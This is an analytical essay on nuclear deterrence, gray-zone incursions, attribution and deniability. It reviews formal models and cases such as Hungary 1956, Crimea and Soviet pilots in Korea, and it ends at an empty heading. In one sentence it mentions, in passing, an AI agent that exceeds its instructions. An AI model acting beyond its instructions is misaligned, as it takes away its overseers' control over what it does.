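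Schram describes conventional forces and nuclear risks as imperfect substitutes. If both sides value the asset highly, more nuclear danger usually lets the defender deter a challenge with fewer troops. If neither values it much, the defender needs more troops as the danger rises, and may decide that they aren't worth the money. Greater danger can then encourage a challenge, because the challenger only needs to know that the defender wants the asset too little to fight. Schram grants that this seems odd when the challenger barely wants the asset either.

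He thinks the high-value case fits West Germany in the Cold War, where nuclear risk let the West deter an invasion with a smaller army than it would otherwise have needed. The low-value case fits many crises outside Europe. Using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam, for example, might have forced the United States to commit even more troops, because it would have needed better odds to accept the added danger. President Eisenhower's policy of relying on nuclear threats in place of large conventional forces would also have worked badly for protecting minor assets, because it probably raised the amount of force needed for deterrence while reducing the amount available.

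A state defending a small stake may therefore want less nuclear risk, which is nearly the opposite of Schelling's advice to seem occasionally unreasonable. In an extension of the model, the defender can set the nuclear hazard without penalty, and it sometimes chooses a lower one to make its threat to fight believable. In practice, that might mean moving missile units away from the border or keeping a hotline open. In the illustrative example, if the defender could confine the fight so that n fell from 0.01 to 0.001, it would fight for any stake of at least 1, including the bridge worth 3. The challenger would still try to take the bridge, though, because it would also accept war at that level of risk.

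The model also predicts fewer wars as nuclear risk rises, which Schram counts as theoretical support for a "nuclear peace." Some wars are avoided because challengers hold back, and others because defenders accept a fait accompli. Both would appear in a historical record as years without war, but only the first is evidence of prevention.

### Short wars and long ones

Powell and Schram disagree about what happens when a state sends more troops. In Powell's model additional force always makes escalation more likely. In Schram's it can make escalation less likely, because a lopsided war is over sooner and leaves less time for accidents. The illustrative numbers, with n = 0.01, show the size of the effect:

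| Defender's chance of winning | Expected length of war | Chance of a nuclear exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.4% |
| 0.9 (or 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 (or 0.01) | 0.1 | 0.1% |

A very weak defender is as safe from nuclear war as a very strong one, because the fighting ends quickly in both cases. Schram concludes that a defender preparing for a fight may respond to nuclear danger by sending far more troops or far fewer. This result is clearest when the defender would have been strong or weak even without nuclear weapons. When each side is about equally likely to win, other effects can outweigh it.

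His main historical example is the Soviet invasion of Hungary in November 1956. In his terms, the Soviet Union was the defender because it was protecting its control of Hungary, and the West was the challenger that might have backed the revolution. Moscow sent 30,000 troops and crushed the revolt in eight days. When Khrushchev's son later asked why the Americans had not stepped in, Khrushchev answered that they possibly "did not have time to do so."

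Schram sees the same logic in Kashmir in 2019. When India revoked the region's autonomy, it sent in 40,000 to 45,000 additional soldiers and police, which left Pakistan with few ways to respond. Both examples fit the theory but don't establish it. Governments have many reasons to end a revolt quickly, as Schram says of Hungary, and he had no access to the Indian government's deliberations. Neither stake was small. His formal result about shortening wars also assumes that both sides value the issue highly, so it is of little use for predicting how hard a state would fight over something minor, such as a bridge.

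The disagreement about force comes down to whether nuclear risk depends more on how big a fight is or on how long it lasts. *Threading the Needle* (2025), an article on how nuclear powers use conventional force to coerce each other, suggests that both matter. It lists the limits that a state might observe to keep the risk tolerable:

- fighting only within a certain area
- leaving some targets alone, such as bases for missile submarines
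- using fewer troops and fewer types of weapon
- finishing quickly

These limits can conflict. A brigade might clear the bridge in an hour while a platoon would need a week, but policymakers tend to see larger operations as more likely to escalate. Schram also acknowledges this problem, and suggests that later models should allow for the possibility that a large opening attack or rushed decisions raise the risk of escalation.

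His prediction about small stakes holds even if conventional wars end at a fixed rate λ, no matter how even the forces are. The defender then fights only if λpv_D ≥ nN_D + c_D. Nuclear risk enters the right-hand side as before, and with the same illustrative costs it still multiplies the smallest stake worth fighting for by 11.

### How well the models fit the bridge

Several other assumptions matter more. One, in the basic version of Schram's game, is that each side knows exactly how much the other values the asset. Real governments don't know this, and a defender who would never fight has good reason to pretend that it would. Schram therefore also analyzes a version in which the challenger is unsure whether the defender cares a little or a lot. A defender who cares a little sometimes bluffs by sending as many troops as one who cares a lot would. A defender who cares a lot can sometimes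 respond by sending more troops than it needs, so many that matching them isn't worthwhile for the bluffer. All of Schram's results about nuclear risk and force also hold in this version.

A garrison also gives the defender a peaceful way to show that it is serious. According to Schram, raising the nuclear risk in Powell's model harms the defender only if war breaks out, so an irresolute defender can do it as easily as a resolute one. A resolute defender can prove its resolve only by sometimes going to war. A garrison costs money even if nobody attacks, so it is better evidence of resolve than a threat. But a government with two hundred minor bridges would have to pay for many garrisons, and each would have to cost more than a bluffer would spend on that bridge.

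Schram's game is less realistic about who prepares for the fight. Only the defender can arm, and Schram notes that letting the challenger arm as well would sometimes undermine his results. In a real seizure, the attacker chooses the place, the time and the size of the force. In the illustrative example with nuclear risk, the smallest stake the defender would fight for is 11 × (1−p), where p is the defender's chance of winning. That stake is 1.1 when the defender has a 90 percent chance of winning and 9.9 when it has a 10 percent chance. An attacker who can look for weakly held places will therefore find quite valuable assets that the defender would not fight for. The models probably understate how exposed such places are.

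The game also ends after one challenge. If the challenger comes back for fifty bridges worth 3 each, a defender who treats each one as a separate game gives up all fifty, although it would certainly have fought for the whole set. Counting the later bridges in the value of the first corrects for this and makes the defender more willing to fight, but it assumes the disputed point, that giving up one bridge leads to an attack on the next. A single-round game can't show whether it does, because that depends on what the challenger wants and what it learns.

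All of these models also limit how the two sides can respond. Schram's defender can either accept the loss or fight a war with a given level of risk, but it cannot retake the bridge and stop there. It also cannot threaten to use a nuclear weapon deliberately, although *Threading the Needle* points out that nuclear powers have often made such threats, even when their survival was not at stake. The article argues that these threats are less credible when the challenger has a strong second-strike capability. If so, leaving them out of the model matters little for a dispute over a bridge between two countries with secure arsenals, but it matters more if the challenger's arsenal is vulnerable.

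Finally, these games leave out deniability, because the defender knows at once that a challenge has occurred, who made it and that it was deliberate. Schram lists gray-zone conflict over low-value assets as a subject for further work, and he has written a separate model with Andres Gannon, Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay on why capable states choose contests short of war. Other theorists have modeled deterrence when the defender can't be sure who attacked. A chance of fighting the wrong country would add to the expected losses on the right-hand side of the defender's condition. This would make no difference for a bridge worth 3, because nuclear risk already makes the defender unwilling to fight for it, but it could matter for a bridge worth 6, which the defender would only just be willing to fight for.

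## Does small-scale aggression show that deterrence failed?

In Schram's game, the challenger decides only whether to go after the asset. Real attackers also decide how much force to use, and the neighbor that sent thirty men to the bridge might have sent three thousand. Whether the seizure is evidence for or against deterrence depends largely on why the neighbor sent so few.

Many analysts would say the attacker found a gap in deterrence. The defender's threats cover invasions, so an attacker that stays well below that level gets what it wants without serious consequences. Brookings' *Paint It Black* (March 2026) takes this view of China's pressure on Taiwan, arguing that Beijing expects to use the gray zone "without paying meaningful costs" because Washington and Taipei are averse to risk. International law can make such a gap easier to find. According to *Legal Deterrence by Denial* (2025),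 governments can tell from legal norms which acts will meet military retaliation and which carry relatively little risk of immediate escalation.

The threat may instead have limited the attack, if the attacker wanted the whole town and had the troops to take it but feared a wider war. In *The Shadow of Deterrence*, Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) built a formal model that covers both possibilities and used it to study Russia.

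### Efficiency and fear

An attacker might use little force because it is efficient, meaning that the gain from sending more soldiers would not justify sending them, or because using more force could draw the defender or its allies into a larger war. The following numbers are illustrative and much simpler than the model. One attacker wants only the bridge and the other wants the town.

| Force sent | Gain minus cost if it wants the bridge | Gain minus cost if it wants the town | Expected loss from escalation |
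|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty men | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 |
| A battalion | 6 − 4 = 2 | 20 − 4 = 16 | 15 |
| A division | 7 − 12 = −5 | 22 − 12 = 10 | 30 |

If nobody threatens to escalate, the last column doesn't matter. The attacker that wants the bridge sends thirty men, and the one that wants the town sends a battalion. It doesn't send a division because the burden of deploying the extra troops would outweigh the benefit. The threat of escalation reduces the battalion's value to 16 − 15 = 1, so the attacker that wants the town sends thirty men instead.

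The defender sees thirty men in both cases. The threat of war prevented neither incursion, but it limited the one by the attacker that wanted the town. To tell the two attackers apart, an observer would have to see what each does when the defender is less likely to fight. Delafield, Fishbein and colleagues (2022) propose this test in *Rethinking Deterrence in Gray Zone Conflict*, a short summary of the same research. Deterrence is at least partly working if attackers hold back more when the threat of war is greater, and it probably isn't working if the threat makes no difference to what they do.

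### The test on Russia

Delafield and colleagues first compare three countries that differed in how likely NATO was to defend them. Estonia joined the alliance in 2004. When it removed a Soviet-era statue in 2007, Russia launched denial-of-service attacks, which overload websites with traffic, and Estonian law enforcement dealt with them. In Georgia, where NATO was very unlikely to respond, Russia intervened openly in 2008. Ukraine was also outside NATO but bordered some of its members. Delafield and colleagues, writing shortly before the full invasion of 2022, rank Ukraine between the other two in both NATO's interest in it and the force Russia had used there.

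Gannon and colleagues also analyzed 82 Russian interventions between 1994 and 2018. They report NATO membership as their measure of deterrence, and they rate intensity by the means Russia used, with cyberattacks and election interference below special operations. Russia's interventions were less intense against NATO members. Russia might use special operations where the deterrent threat was weak, but it shifted to hacking and election interference where the threat was strong. In the 2024 article, they conclude that NATO's threat appears to restrain Russia "in part."

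Fear of escalation would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between members and non-members. Members may have better police forces, have fewer disputed regions, or matter less to Moscow. Delafield and colleagues argue against the last explanation. They say Ukraine mattered more to Russia than Georgia did, because of the naval port at Sevastopol in Crimea, yet Russia used more restraint in Ukraine.

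That answer depends on how one measures restraint. Russia used milder methods in Crimea than in Georgia, but Crimea is about twice the combined size of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, the regions of Georgia where Russia intervened. Russia may also have used unmarked soldiers in Crimea because they were enough to take it.

The data include only interventions, so they can show that Russia used milder methods against NATO members but not how often it left them alone. They also can't separate the effect of nuclear weapons from that of NATO's conventional forces, since a new member gains the protection of both at once.

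### When the small attack stops working

Russia abandoned its limited approach in February 2022. Less than six weeks earlier, Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2022) had argued in *Why Did Russia Escalate Its Gray Zone Conflict in Ukraine?* that the approach was failing. Russian-backed separatists were gradually losing, Russian cyberattacks had little effect on the battlefield, and Ukraine was leaning further toward the West. The United States had committed $2.5 billion in aid to Ukraine since 2014. Russia could accept its loss of influence, continue toward a slow defeat, or invade. American intelligence had reported Russian plans for an offensive with up to 175,000 troops.

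On this account, Ukraine's success made the larger war more likely. In the illustrative example, suppose better policing cuts the value of sending thirty men from 4 to 0.5 but would not slow a battalion, which is still worth 1. The attacker now prefers the battalion. If the defender also raises the expected loss from escalation from 15 to 20, the battalion's value falls to −4 and the attacker goes back to sending thirty men. Delafield and colleagues therefore want NATO to improve its capabilities against large and small attacks together. Schram's *When Deterrence Fails* reaches a similar result with the roles changed. A state that uses low-level force to slow a rival's rise can end up worse off if it gets better at using that force.

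However, the invasion doesn't show why Russia had held back before. An attacker that fears nobody will also escalate if its limited method stops working. In the example, the attacker that wants only the bridge would switch to a battalion, worth 2, once sending thirty men was worth only 0.5. Russia may have limited its war after 2014 because it feared NATO, or because it expected limited methods to succeed. In either case, it had a reason to escalate when those methods failed.

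Echevarria (2025), in *Weaponizing Risk*, puts more weight on NATO's preparations, arguing that NATO had designed its deterrence measures mainly for attacks like those of 2014 and that Russia deterred it from entering the war in 2022. Gannon and colleagues had themselves noted that the Biden administration was signaling it would not send large numbers of troops to Ukraine. If fear of NATO had kept Russia's war small, that signal would have removed part of the reason for restraint.

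### What a count of incursions leaves out

Any list of incursions leaves out the ones that deterrence prevented. Political scientists distinguish general deterrence, which stops a state from making a challenge, from immediate deterrence, which tries to make the state back down after it has made one. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) explain that a state that starts a crisis has already considered the defender's visible characteristics, so what works in general deterrence may not work in immediate deterrence.

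Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, uses this to explain a puzzling dispute. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett studied 58 crises in which one state threatened to defend another against attack, and judged that the threat worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten of these cases as real tests of deterrence and found at most two successes. They excluded many of the others for lack of evidence that the attacker seriously meant to attack or that the defender seriously meant to defend.

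Fearon argues that such exclusions should lower the success rate even if deterrence works well. If a defender looks likely to fight, only a challenger that badly wants the prize will start a crisis, and that challenger is hard to stop. The most credible threats have already deterred everyone else, so they tend to fail most often in crises.

Suppose that a state has 100 opportunities to seize something across the river, and that a nuclear threat changes its behavior as follows:

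| Without the threat | Opportunities | With the threat |
|---|---|---|
| It seizes a town | 20 | 15 bridge seizures, 5 with no seizure |
| It seizes a bridge | 20 | 10 bridge seizures, 10 with no seizure |
| It does nothing | 60 | 60 with no seizure |

The threat prevents 15 seizures and reduces another 15 from a town to a bridge, so it changes the outcome in 30 of the 40 cases where it could have mattered. But a historian who lists the incursions will find 25 seized bridges and probably record 25 failures of deterrence. The historian can't distinguish the 15 prevented seizures from the 60 occasions when the state wanted nothing. Bridge seizures also rise from 20 to 25, which could be mistaken for evidence of the stability-instability paradox. The list would be the same if the threat had no effect and the state had only ever wanted 25 bridges.

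Better coding of outcomes can help a little. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* presents data on threats to protect other states between 1895 and 1985 and codes compromise as a midpoint between success and failure, so a threat that partly works gets some credit. To give the same credit in the 15 reduced seizures, though, a researcher would have to know that the attacker had wanted the town.

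### Small gains that add up

People who lose a bridge may not care that the attacker wanted the whole town. Delafield and colleagues accept that gray-zone conflict is costly and destructive even when it reflects a kind of deterrence success. Limiting the size of each seizure also doesn't limit the total. If all 15 reduced seizures happen around one town, the attacker may still end up controlling it through salami tactics. The threat would then have changed only how the attacker took the town and perhaps how long it needed.

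Small attacks can also prepare for larger ones. *Salami Tactics* points out that even a failed attempt can show an attacker how much its rival cares and where to try next. Brookings describes China's gray-zone activity as a campaign to weaken Taiwan and create the conditions for winning a war. If that is right, China's present restraint is weak evidence that deterrence will hold later. But small gains don't always accumulate. According to War on the Rocks, these campaigns are less efficient than people often claim, and their targets usually recognize them as aggression. Russia's campaign had pushed most of Ukraine toward the West by early 2022.

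A defender still has to decide whether to respond now or wait. Gannon and colleagues suggest that tolerating some gray-zone conflict may be prudent because it can relieve pressure without war. *Shadow Risk*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that waiting can be dangerous. In late 2021, CSIS ran 20 simulations of a crisis over Kinmen, a group of Taiwanese islands about 10 kilometers from mainland China. The teams playing the United States could choose long-term military measures in ten of the simulations and had only immediate ones in the rest.

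In the first round, half the teams with only immediate options recommended announcing that the United States would escort ships and aircraft to Kinmen. Among the teams with long-term options, the most common choice, made by a third, was to announce a gradual increase in American forces in the region, and these teams thought the crisis less likely to escalate. When the crisis continued into a second round, the teams that had put off a response tended to challenge China directly and send naval forces near Kinmen. Most teams with only immediate options chose a milder response than before, typically sending aircraft to existing bases in Alaska or Japan.

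CSIS calls this "shadow risk" and concludes that limited early responses could make forceful ones unnecessary later. That is plausible, but 20 games are weak evidence for it. Some of the reversal might have happened anyway, because teams that began mildly had more room to escalate and those that began strongly had more room to step back. The players also faced no real danger of war, which may have made an early confrontation look safer than it would be.

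### What evidence would separate the explanations

The attacker's records would be the best evidence, because they might show whether leaders planned to take the town but dropped the plan for fear of escalation. Historians seldom see them until decades later.

Until then, researchers can learn more by studying one country before and after its protection changes than by comparing different countries, because one country's geography and value to the attacker stay much the same. Finland joined NATO in 2023. If Russia then used milder methods against Finland, fear of escalation would be a good explanation, whereas unchanged behavior would suggest a gap in deterrence. The war in Ukraine complicates this comparison because it has tied down much of the Russian army, which would have left fewer troops for Finland even if Finland had not joined NATO.

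If a nuclear power sends only a few unmarked soldiers into a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor allies, fear of nuclear war can't be the reason it sent so few. Fear of nuclear war is a better explanation when an attacker keeps its operation small even though this makes the operation harder, for instance by letting thirty soldiers lose a bridge when its artillery across the river could have saved them.

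## What difference does deniability make?

The attacker might also have held its artillery back because firing it would have shown whose soldiers were on the bridge. A government that wants to deny an operation has to keep it small, whatever it thinks about nuclear war. What it gains depends partly on whether anyone believes the denial. A defender who doesn't know which neighbor sent the men may punish nobody, but even one who knows may find the denial useful because it offers a way to avoid a larger fight.

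### How one attacker shelters another

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender who is unsure. They had cyberattacks in mind, but the logic is general:

1. One of several potential attackers gets a chance to attack and decides whether to take it. (Sometimes nobody gets a chance.)
2. The defender sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence about whether an attack took place and who was responsible. The signal can be wrong.
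3. The defender decides whom to punish, if anyone. It benefits from punishing the guilty party and loses by punishing an innocent one.

The defender can miss an attack, raise a false alarm, or blame the wrong party. The last mistake nearly caused real harm in 1998, when American investigators blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computer networks. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the intrusions seemed to originate, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

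To see how blame works in the model, suppose either of two neighbors, A and B, could have sent the men to the bridge. The evidence points to the real culprit 80 percent of the time and to the other neighbor 20 percent. The defender retaliates only if it is more than 70 percent sure who did it.

If A and B attack equally often, evidence that points to B is right 80 percent of the time, and the defender punishes B. If A attacks three times as often as B, then out of 400 attacks, A is responsible for 300 and B for 100. The evidence points to B in 80 of B's attacks and 60 of A's. Evidence that points to B is now right in 80 of 140 cases, or about 57 percent of the time, and the defender doesn't punish B.

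The evidence is as accurate as before, but A's aggression now lets B escape punishment entirely. After an attack by B, the defender either distrusts evidence that correctly points to B or punishes A because the evidence wrongly points there. If fear of punishment had been holding B back, B will attack more. Those attacks make B more suspect again, and the defender's confidence in evidence against B returns to 70 percent once B attacks about 58 percent as often as A. B's extra attacks should therefore level off around that rate.

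Baliga and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, every other attacker attacks at least as often as before, and usually more. They use the result to criticize the 2018 American cyber strategy, which focused on Russia and China. Neglecting other attackers encourages them, which makes Russia and China less suspect when an attack occurs and gives those two countries more opportunities to attack.

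An attacker can also hide by imitating another state. In the model, the best state to impersonate is one that attacks often and whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea already had a reputation for hacking at the time. The example fits the model, but it doesn't show how often attackers do this.

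For most border bridges, only one foreign country is a plausible suspect, so an attacker's ability to hide behind other countries probably matters less on a river than on the internet. But an attacker can also hide behind the possibility of an accident. Suppose honest mistakes are three times as common as deliberate probes, and evidence about intent is 80 percent accurate. When a trespass looks deliberate, the defender can again be only about 57 percent sure that it was. The same doubt can arise over a missile that lands in Poland or an AI agent that exceeds its instructions.

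### Evidence that makes things worse

It seems obvious that better attribution should improve deterrence. Baliga and colleagues find that some improvements always help, or at least never hurt:

- detecting more attacks, if the defender always identifies the culprits in the new cases correctly
- having fewer false alarms
- detecting more attacks without any change in how well the defender identifies culprits
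- missing an attack altogether instead of detecting it with evidence too weak to justify punishing the culprit

Vague evidence about one attacker's raids can make the defender doubt its evidence about everyone else. On a border, clear markings and a hotline between local commanders would reduce false alarms by preventing some honest mistakes, so any remaining trespass would look more suspicious.

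Other improvements can backfire. Baliga and colleagues give an example in which Israel and Saudi Arabia can each attack Iran, and Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks but is sure enough about the rest to retaliate. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 percent. Then Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look like Saudi attacks. Evidence against Saudi Arabia no longer makes Iran sure enough to retaliate, so the Saudis attack more. The additional Saudi attacks also weaken Iran's evidence against Israel. In the end, Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

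Very strong evidence can also weaken deterrence by making ordinary evidence less convincing. Suppose American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses. The code gives them proof in some cases, but when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers and the code is missing, they wonder whether it was an attack at all. In the numerical version of this example, the United States retaliates after the weaker evidence only one third of the time, down from two thirds. North Korea then attacks on a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter.

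A defender who catalogs every uniform and rifle used across the river could face the same difficulty if thirty men arrive carrying nothing identifiable. These examples show that better evidence can backfire, but not that it usually does. They also assume that attackers know roughly what the defender can detect.

### Promising to retaliate

Retaliation can't prevent an attack that has already happened, so the defender has less reason to retaliate than it wanted its enemies to believe. Baliga and colleagues ask what happens if the defender can commit in advance to how it will respond, for instance by giving commanders standing orders. They find that commitment never makes any attacker more aggressive and generally makes attackers less aggressive.

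But the best commitment can mean retaliating less often after weaker evidence. In another example, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time after either moderate or strong evidence. With the best commitment, it retaliates three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after moderate evidence. This policy deters so many attacks that moderate evidence is more likely than before to be a false alarm.

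This is a reason against holding a government responsible for every armed man who crosses from its side of the river, a rule similar to the one Richard Clarke and Robert Knake have proposed for cyberattacks that come from a country's territory. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga warns against promising overwhelming retaliation at any sign of an attack. A third party that wanted a war between two countries could stage an attack to trigger that retaliation.

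### How sure is sure enough?

The 70 percent bar in the example with A and B depends on what the defender plans to do. In the model, a response is worthwhile only if the defender's confidence is higher than

1 − (benefit of the response ÷ extra cost if the target is innocent).

With invented numbers, the bar looks like this for three responses:

| Response | Benefit | Extra cost if the target is innocent | Confidence needed |
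|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Shelling a barracks | 3 | 10 | 70% |
| A nuclear strike | 4 | 1,000 | 99.6% |

Harsher retaliation requires stronger evidence of who was responsible, because the harm from a mistake grows much faster than the benefit of being right. A government can lift mistaken sanctions and apologize, but a mistaken nuclear strike would kill vast numbers of people in a country that had done nothing, and might start a nuclear war with it.

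Even 99.6 percent is too low for a dispute over a bridge, because the table gives the nuclear strike a positive benefit. Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender always wants to punish an attacker it has identified, so that they can study attribution separately from credibility. But against a neighbor with a second-strike capability, the benefit is negative, and no amount of evidence would be enough. Deniability therefore weakens the nuclear threat only a little, because the small stake already makes it hard to believe. It does more to weaken the threat of intermediate responses such as shelling, which the defender might have been willing to carry out if it could prove who attacked.

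Sanctions require less confidence than shelling, so the defender can use them to punish an attacker it would not dare to shell. In the example where A shelters B, 57 percent confidence is enough. But a mild option can weaken deterrence. At 80 percent confidence, shelling is worth 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 1 to the defender, and sanctions are worth 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.2. A defender with both options therefore chooses sanctions, which the attacker may not mind very much.

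By contrast, Baliga and colleagues find that adding a more destructive weapon never weakens deterrence in their model. They see this as some support for the spirit of the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for nuclear responses to devastating non-nuclear attacks. They acknowledge that the model leaves out objections such as the danger of normalizing nuclear first use. The result matters little for small incursions, because a weapon adds nothing to deterrence if the defender would never be sure enough to use it.

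### Denials that nobody believes

In this model, denial matters only while the defender is in doubt. Baliga and colleagues mention the unmarked soldiers in Ukraine in 2014 as a case where it was hard to tell who was responsible. But there was soon ample evidence of Russian involvement, as Cormac and Aldrich point out in *Grey is the new black* (2018). Moscow continued to deny it.

Cormac and Aldrich use the term "implausible deniability" for operations that are apparent but unacknowledged, and they argue that many famous covert operations were like this. American newspapers reported on the CIA's training of Cuban exiles before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent a Christmas card to the people running Britain's secret war against Egyptian interests in Yemen. By 1964, British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations, in which nobody could prove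 Britain's part, from "deniable" ones, where there might be decent evidence but ministers still thought it politically feasible to deny Britain's part.

In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that governments make such denials to help keep wars limited, and that their rivals sometimes help maintain the denials for the same reason.

His most striking case is the air war over Korea. From late 1950 until the spring of 1953, the Soviet Union secretly deployed an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fly fighters and operate anti-aircraft weapons. They shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft by the Soviet count, according to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), in which three political scientists review the book. The Washington Times (2003) reported that the planes had North Korean markings and the pilots had Chinese uniforms and pseudonyms. The pilots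 also had orders to stay away from United Nations lines and the sea.

American intelligence quickly found out that Soviet pilots were fighting American airmen, and the US government decided to keep quiet. Both governments hid more than two years of combat between the airmen of two nuclear powers. The story came out only in the early 1990s, through interviews with the pilots and access to Soviet archives (Arbitter 2020, *Book Review*, Small Wars Journal).

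Carson sees two advantages in this silence. It hides the fighting from politicians and members of the public who would demand retaliation. It also lets the other side infer that the attacker's aims are limited, since a government that hides its pilots and keeps them away from the front probably doesn't want a bigger war. Carson's *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) describes the result as a "backstage," where rivals can break the agreed limits of a war without creating pressure to escalate further. He calls the cooperation "collusion," but Lawfare notes that it is mostly tacit.

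The book covers the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. In the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, John Schuessler reports that Carson's theory correctly explains both the outcome and the reasoning in 12 of 16 interventions. That is a good record, but the reviewers raise several problems:

- **The stakes.** Schuessler argues that the great powers could afford to lose these conflicts, and that this may be why they were willing to fight in secret. He doubts that the theory would apply to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan.
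- **The type of government.** Jessica Weeks suggests that autocrats may be both more willing to take military risks and better able to keep secrets. If so, a link between dangerous operations and secrecy need not mean that fear of escalation caused the secrecy.
- **Looking weak.** Weeks also notes that a democratic leader who responds in secret may appear to be doing nothing. Carson accepts this as a real disadvantage, and says it could explain why some leaders combine secret operations with a milder public response.

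The theory is also hard to apply to the bridge because Carson's cases are interventions in other people's wars, where the public at home might never learn who was flying a particular plane. The people of a border town can see that someone has taken their bridge, so their government can decline to say who did it but can't hide the loss. An ally hundreds of miles away would find it easier to keep quiet.

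Cormac and Aldrich agree that open secrets can prevent escalation, but they give other reasons for using them. One is to send a message. In 1980, Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that British intelligence was arming Afghan rebels, because a denial would have reduced the pressure on Moscow to seek a settlement. Another is to slow down the other side's response. If Russia's role in an operation is visible but unacknowledged, NATO members may disagree about whether an outside attack has happened.

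They also urge caution about the role of nuclear weapons, since Britain used similar methods against Egypt and Indonesia, which had no nuclear weapons. If states similarly deny small attacks on non-nuclear opponents, fear of nuclear war can't explain all the denials. Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, goes further and challenges explanations based on risk in general. He argues that covert action serves the stories about security threats that matter to the audiences who keep leaders in power.

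### An excuse for both sides

If the neighboring government denies involvement and says the men at the bridge are bandits, the defender can call the seizure a crime and send the police. It can also wait a day without looking as if it has surrendered to a foreign army. It wouldn't have these options if the neighbor announced that its army had taken the bridge, because it would then have to respond to an invasion or visibly accept one.

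Denial makes it easier for the attacker to withdraw its men. It also makes their defeat easier to accept, because a government that has disowned the men can't easily demand revenge for them. In February 2018, dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria, and Cormac and Aldrich say that Moscow's refusal to acknowledge them helped defuse a potential crisis.

The attacker's denial can make it safer for the defender to retake the bridge by force. In Schram's model, a defender who can keep a fight from escalating becomes willing to fight for smaller stakes, and denial may help the defender keep the fight limited. The defender might therefore retake a bridge that it would have given up if the attacker had openly claimed it and promised to defend it.

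Denial makes incursions more frequent by weakening punishment, but it may also make each one less dangerous by strengthening containment. Suppose an open seizure carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of nuclear war and a denied one carries a 1 in 50,000 risk. Denial then reduces the total danger if it multiplies the number of seizures by less than five. Nobody knows the real figures, and the net effect could differ from one border to another.

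The evidence for the two effects also differs. The effect on punishment follows from a formal model, illustrated mainly by cyberattacks. The effect on containment rests on archives showing that governments kept silent because they feared escalation. The archives are good evidence of motive, but they don't prove that silence prevented a larger war. The Korean War may have stayed limited partly because Soviet pilots kept away from the front and both governments already wanted to avoid a wider conflict.

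Denial could even increase the danger over time. Cormac and Aldrich warn that constant rumors and half-hidden operations can raise tensions, and that the government behind them may lose control of what it has started. A defender that accepts every denial also leaves itself open to salami tactics.

Better attribution doesn't necessarily end deniable operations. De Buchet (2025) argues in *Crisis of Secrecy* that better attribution has greatly strengthened NATO's collective response to Russian operations, and that Russia has adapted by carrying out attacks that others can identify but that it won't acknowledge.

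### Keeping the bridge

An incursion is easier to deny when the intruders leave within hours. If they stay, they need supplies and replacements, which the defender can trace, and it becomes harder to hide who they are. Their government can't claim for long that they crossed by mistake, because a lost patrol would not stay for a month. It can claim that they are volunteers for much longer, since no amount of evidence can force it to admit that they aren't.

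Dan Reiter, another reviewer in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, also points out that the more troops a state sends, the less likely it is to keep them secret. When China entered the Korean War in 1950, it wanted to drive American forces off the peninsula, and a force small enough to hide could not have done that. China intervened overtly, although it called its soldiers volunteers.

Russia's operations in Ukraine in 2014 show two ways of dealing with the problem. In Crimea, unmarked soldiers took control and Russia annexed the peninsula within weeks. A state can't annex a place while denying any part in taking it, so the denial only had to last until the best moment for resistance had passed. Cormac and Aldrich say that gradual, ambiguous operations like Russia's have often done their damage by the time the target can investigate or retaliate. In the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine, local and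 irregular forces held the ground with Russian supplies and advice, and Moscow kept up its denials for longer. Putin eventually admitted Russian involvement, though he distinguished covert operatives from regular soldiers.

Once a government openly claims the territory, denial no longer helps either side. The attacker can't withdraw without backing down, and the defender can't treat the loss as a police matter. The attacker then keeps the bridge only if the defender is unwilling or unable to take it back from a known opponent. A government that wants to keep the bridge and still deny involvement has to rely on proxies to hold it, and they may not leave when told to.

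## What do data on territorial seizures show?

Seizures on the scale of the bridge happen often enough for researchers to count them. Dan Altman did so for *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, a 2017 article on how states take land from their rivals. His 2018 NSI briefing, *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, draws on that article and compares the options to those of an armed robber facing a rich man who is holding his wallet. The robber can use brute force, shooting the man and taking the wallet. He can use coercion, threatening to shoot unless the man hands it over. Or he can attempt a fait accompli, grabbing the wallet and betting that the man won't attack him to get it back.

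Altman applied these categories to territorial gains since 1918. He counted attempts to conquer a whole state as brute force (Iraq in Kuwait, 1990), land that a state gave up under threat as coercion (the Sudetenland, 1938), and attempts to conquer a small part of a state as faits accomplis (Crimea, 2014). He concluded that states gain land mostly by seizing it rather than by using threats to make others hand it over. The coding is rough, and he calls it a starting point. He defines a fait accompli by the attacker's hope that the other side will give way, but he sorts the cases by how much land the attacker tried to take. Seizing one province would therefore count as a fait accompli even if the attacker was willing to fight a long war for it.

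### From whole countries to small pieces

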